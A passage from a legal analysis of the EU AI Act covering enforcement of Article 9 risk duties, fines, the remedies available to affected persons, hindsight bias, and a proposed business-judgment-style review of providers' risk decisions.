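Article 82 makes the dispute over the words "is judged to be acceptable" less important. Even if Article 9 only required the provider's sincere judgement, the authority could still order changes based on its own judgement. The dispute would still matter for fines, because a provider that complied with the Act cannot be fined for infringing it. EU product law has long contained similar clauses because legislators cannot foresee every danger, though providers may find it unfair to have to change a product that follows all the rules.

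### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

A market surveillance authority with experience of lifts or radios may know little about discrimination. Article 77 therefore lets equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that enforce rights obtain documents about an AI system. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, which it must do within a reasonable time and with their close involvement. Article 77 does not let these bodies order a provider to change anything.

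The 2026 amendments changed how authorities protecting fundamental rights get documentation. *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024) reproduces the original wording, under which these authorities could access documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now have to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must supply it without undue delay and obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, they keep any power under other laws to ask companies directly. The new wording covers information as well as documents and no longer limits access to the uses in Annex III.

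A single point of contact spares companies duplicate requests, but an equality body investigating the ranking program now depends on how quickly another office responds. Before the amendments passed, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* called for revisions to ensure that equality bodies could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documentation. Understanding it may be the hardest part, since an office without a statistician can do little with a file full of error rates.

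### Fines

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties, including Article 9, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2021 proposal would have set it at €20 million or 4%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

| Company | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
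|---|---|---|
| Small firm, turnover €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million (€15 million before the Omnibus) |
| Large company, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

For the small firm, the maximum fine is three times the €200,000 cost of another round of retraining. If the firm thought the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was below one in three, it would expect to save money by skipping the retraining. It would probably worry more about an order to withdraw the program, because it could lose all its sales.

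The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can also make the company's promises legally binding and charge it a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it defies an order. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties based on its own view of the right amount.

### What an affected person can do

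A rejected applicant, borrower or patient has several routes, but none of them asks directly whether the provider was right to accept the risk.

| Route | Against whom | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone who may have infringed the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account | No right to an investigation |
| Explanation under Article 86 | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing on the provider's reasons for accepting the risk |
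| Data protection claim | Whoever is responsible for using the data | Access to data, and compensation, including for distress | The person must prove a breach and damage |
| Discrimination claim | Usually the employer or service provider | Compensation | The person first needs facts that suggest discrimination |
| Product liability claim | The manufacturer | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data | Discrimination alone is not enough |

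The right to complain under the AI Act is weaker than under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must update a complainant on the case within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. Article 85 of the AI Act leaves the complaint procedure to the market surveillance authorities.

The right to an explanation covers most Annex III systems, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and the GDPR often does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court treated a credit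 score as an automated decision in its own right where the lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking of job applicants if recruiters seldom look beyond the top twenty names.

In discrimination cases, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the applicant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected software developer wanted to know whom the company had hired and why. The Court found no right to that information, but held that a complete refusal to disclose it could count against the employer. An explanation under Article 86 may now help an applicant establish such facts, but it will not reveal how the program treated everyone else, which she needs to know to show a pattern.

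Product liability law helps the patient more than the applicant. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of Article 9 could help someone injured by a surgical robot. A carefully reasoned risk file is not a defence in itself, but a manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

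A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a provider's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

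An applicant who wants to sue the ranking firm itself therefore depends on national law. In Germany, for example, breaking a statute can lead to compensation only if the statute is meant to protect individuals. It is unsettled whether Article 9 meets that condition. Recital 42 of the 2021 proposal described the high-risk requirements as reducing risks "for users and affected persons", but the corresponding Recital 64 of the final Act omits those words.

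### Whether hindsight makes reviewers too harsh

Authorities and courts judge a provider's decision after they know what happened. The Münster law professor who defends a cost–benefit reading of the final Article 9 argues that this hindsight will make them too strict, and that providers who expect strict judgments will abandon useful systems.

The argument draws on two findings from psychology. One is hindsight bias, in which people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told a particular outcome rated it more probable than those who were not, and were largely unaware that this had influenced them.

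Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve this patient's pain and lengthen his life. People rated the decision worse when they read that the patient had died than when they read that he had survived, though the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

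An American experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) is closer to the legal problem. Participants judged whether a city should pay, or should have paid, for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided before any flood, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those who were told that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent for not having taken it.

Article 9's judgements about which risks are foreseeable and which are acceptable are both forecasts of this kind. The Münster article adds that AI makes the problem worse, because systems can fail in ways that even their developers could not have anticipated, and a judge without technical training may not believe this after a disaster.

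Hindsight bias is well established, but it applies to some AI harms more than others. The objection is strongest when one dramatic event affects how a reviewer sees an earlier decision, such as a death after the emergency-call software gave a call too low a priority. The evidence against a ranking program is usually a pattern across thousands of applications. If the program wrongly rejected 60 of 100 qualified deaf applicants, that is unlikely to be chance, and the firm could have found the problem by testing.

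A bad outcome can also be real evidence about risk. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks it equally likely that a system has a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-100 chance of causing a death each year. If a death occurs in the first year, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises from 50% to

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

The reviewer would be right to treat the system as more dangerous than before and to order changes. But if the company had good test results that supported the lower figure, the death is much weaker evidence that the company was careless.

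### The business judgment rule

The Münster article's remedy comes from company law. Under the business judgment rule, which American courts developed and many other countries have adopted, judges review whether a director made a decision in good faith, in the company's interests and on sufficient information, not whether it turned out well. Directors can still lose the rule's protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied it to a board that had approved the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute presentation.

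The paper proposes two conditions for Article 9. First, the provider must have acted in good faith. It must not have chosen a metric to hide a problem, and it must explain why it used some metrics and not others. Second, it must have based its decision on sufficient information, which reviewers would check by examining its documentation and internal organisation. A judge can more easily tell whether the ranking firm collected data on deaf applicants than whether a two-point gap is too large.

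The rule protects decisions about a company's own affairs, while Article 9 protects outsiders, which is an obvious objection to applying the rule here. The paper concedes that the rule was not made for third parties or for legal duties, but argues that the reviewer faces the same problem in both settings. The reviewer already knows the outcome of a decision that someone had to make under uncertainty and with conflicting aims.

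This reply gives reviewers a reason to guard against hindsight, but not to defer to the provider. Shareholders profit when a risky decision succeeds, and they can sell their shares or replace the directors, but rejected applicants can do neither. Company law also withdraws the rule's protection from directors who have a personal interest in the decision, and a provider that saves €200,000 by leaving a risk in place always has such an interest. A good-faith test catches a firm that hides an inconvenient metric, but not one that openly chooses a ten-point limit and sincerely believes it is fair.

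EU courts usually review an authority's complex technical assessments only for clear errors. If national courts do the same, and the authority checks only the provider's procedure, the provider may be the only one who ever decides whether its ten-point limit is acceptable.

The proposal is more convincing for fines than for orders. A fine punishes past conduct, and the Act already requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when setting the amount. A firm that tested thoroughly and recorded its reasons should pay little or nothing for a risk it could not have found. An order to correct or withdraw a system protects future applicants, who gain nothing from the firm's good faith. Article 82 supports this distinction, since it lets authorities act against a system even if its provider has done nothing wrong.

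An authority could limit the effect of hindsight in less drastic ways. One official could assess the provider's file before learning what harm occurred, while a colleague evaluates how the system performs now. The authority could also ask what a careful provider would have concluded from the evidence available at the time. Both approaches still let the authority reject the threshold.

### How ready the authorities are

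Member states had to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024 and designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. Delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus do not name the countries that were late, and they may emphasise the problem because they had to justify the postponement. They also call for the AI Office to receive enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the funding to the EU's budget procedure.

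Article 70 requires authorities to have staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Few people have this combination of expertise, and companies pay well for it. The Commission must also designate testing facilities to give authorities technical advice.

The enforcement procedures have applied since 2 August 2026, but no authority can yet penalise a breach of Article 9. Authorities have a year, until Article 9 starts to apply to hiring software, to recruit and train people for a judgement that no authority has yet had to make under the Act. Because of the exemption for programs already on sale by then, equality and data protection law will remain the main check on many such programs.
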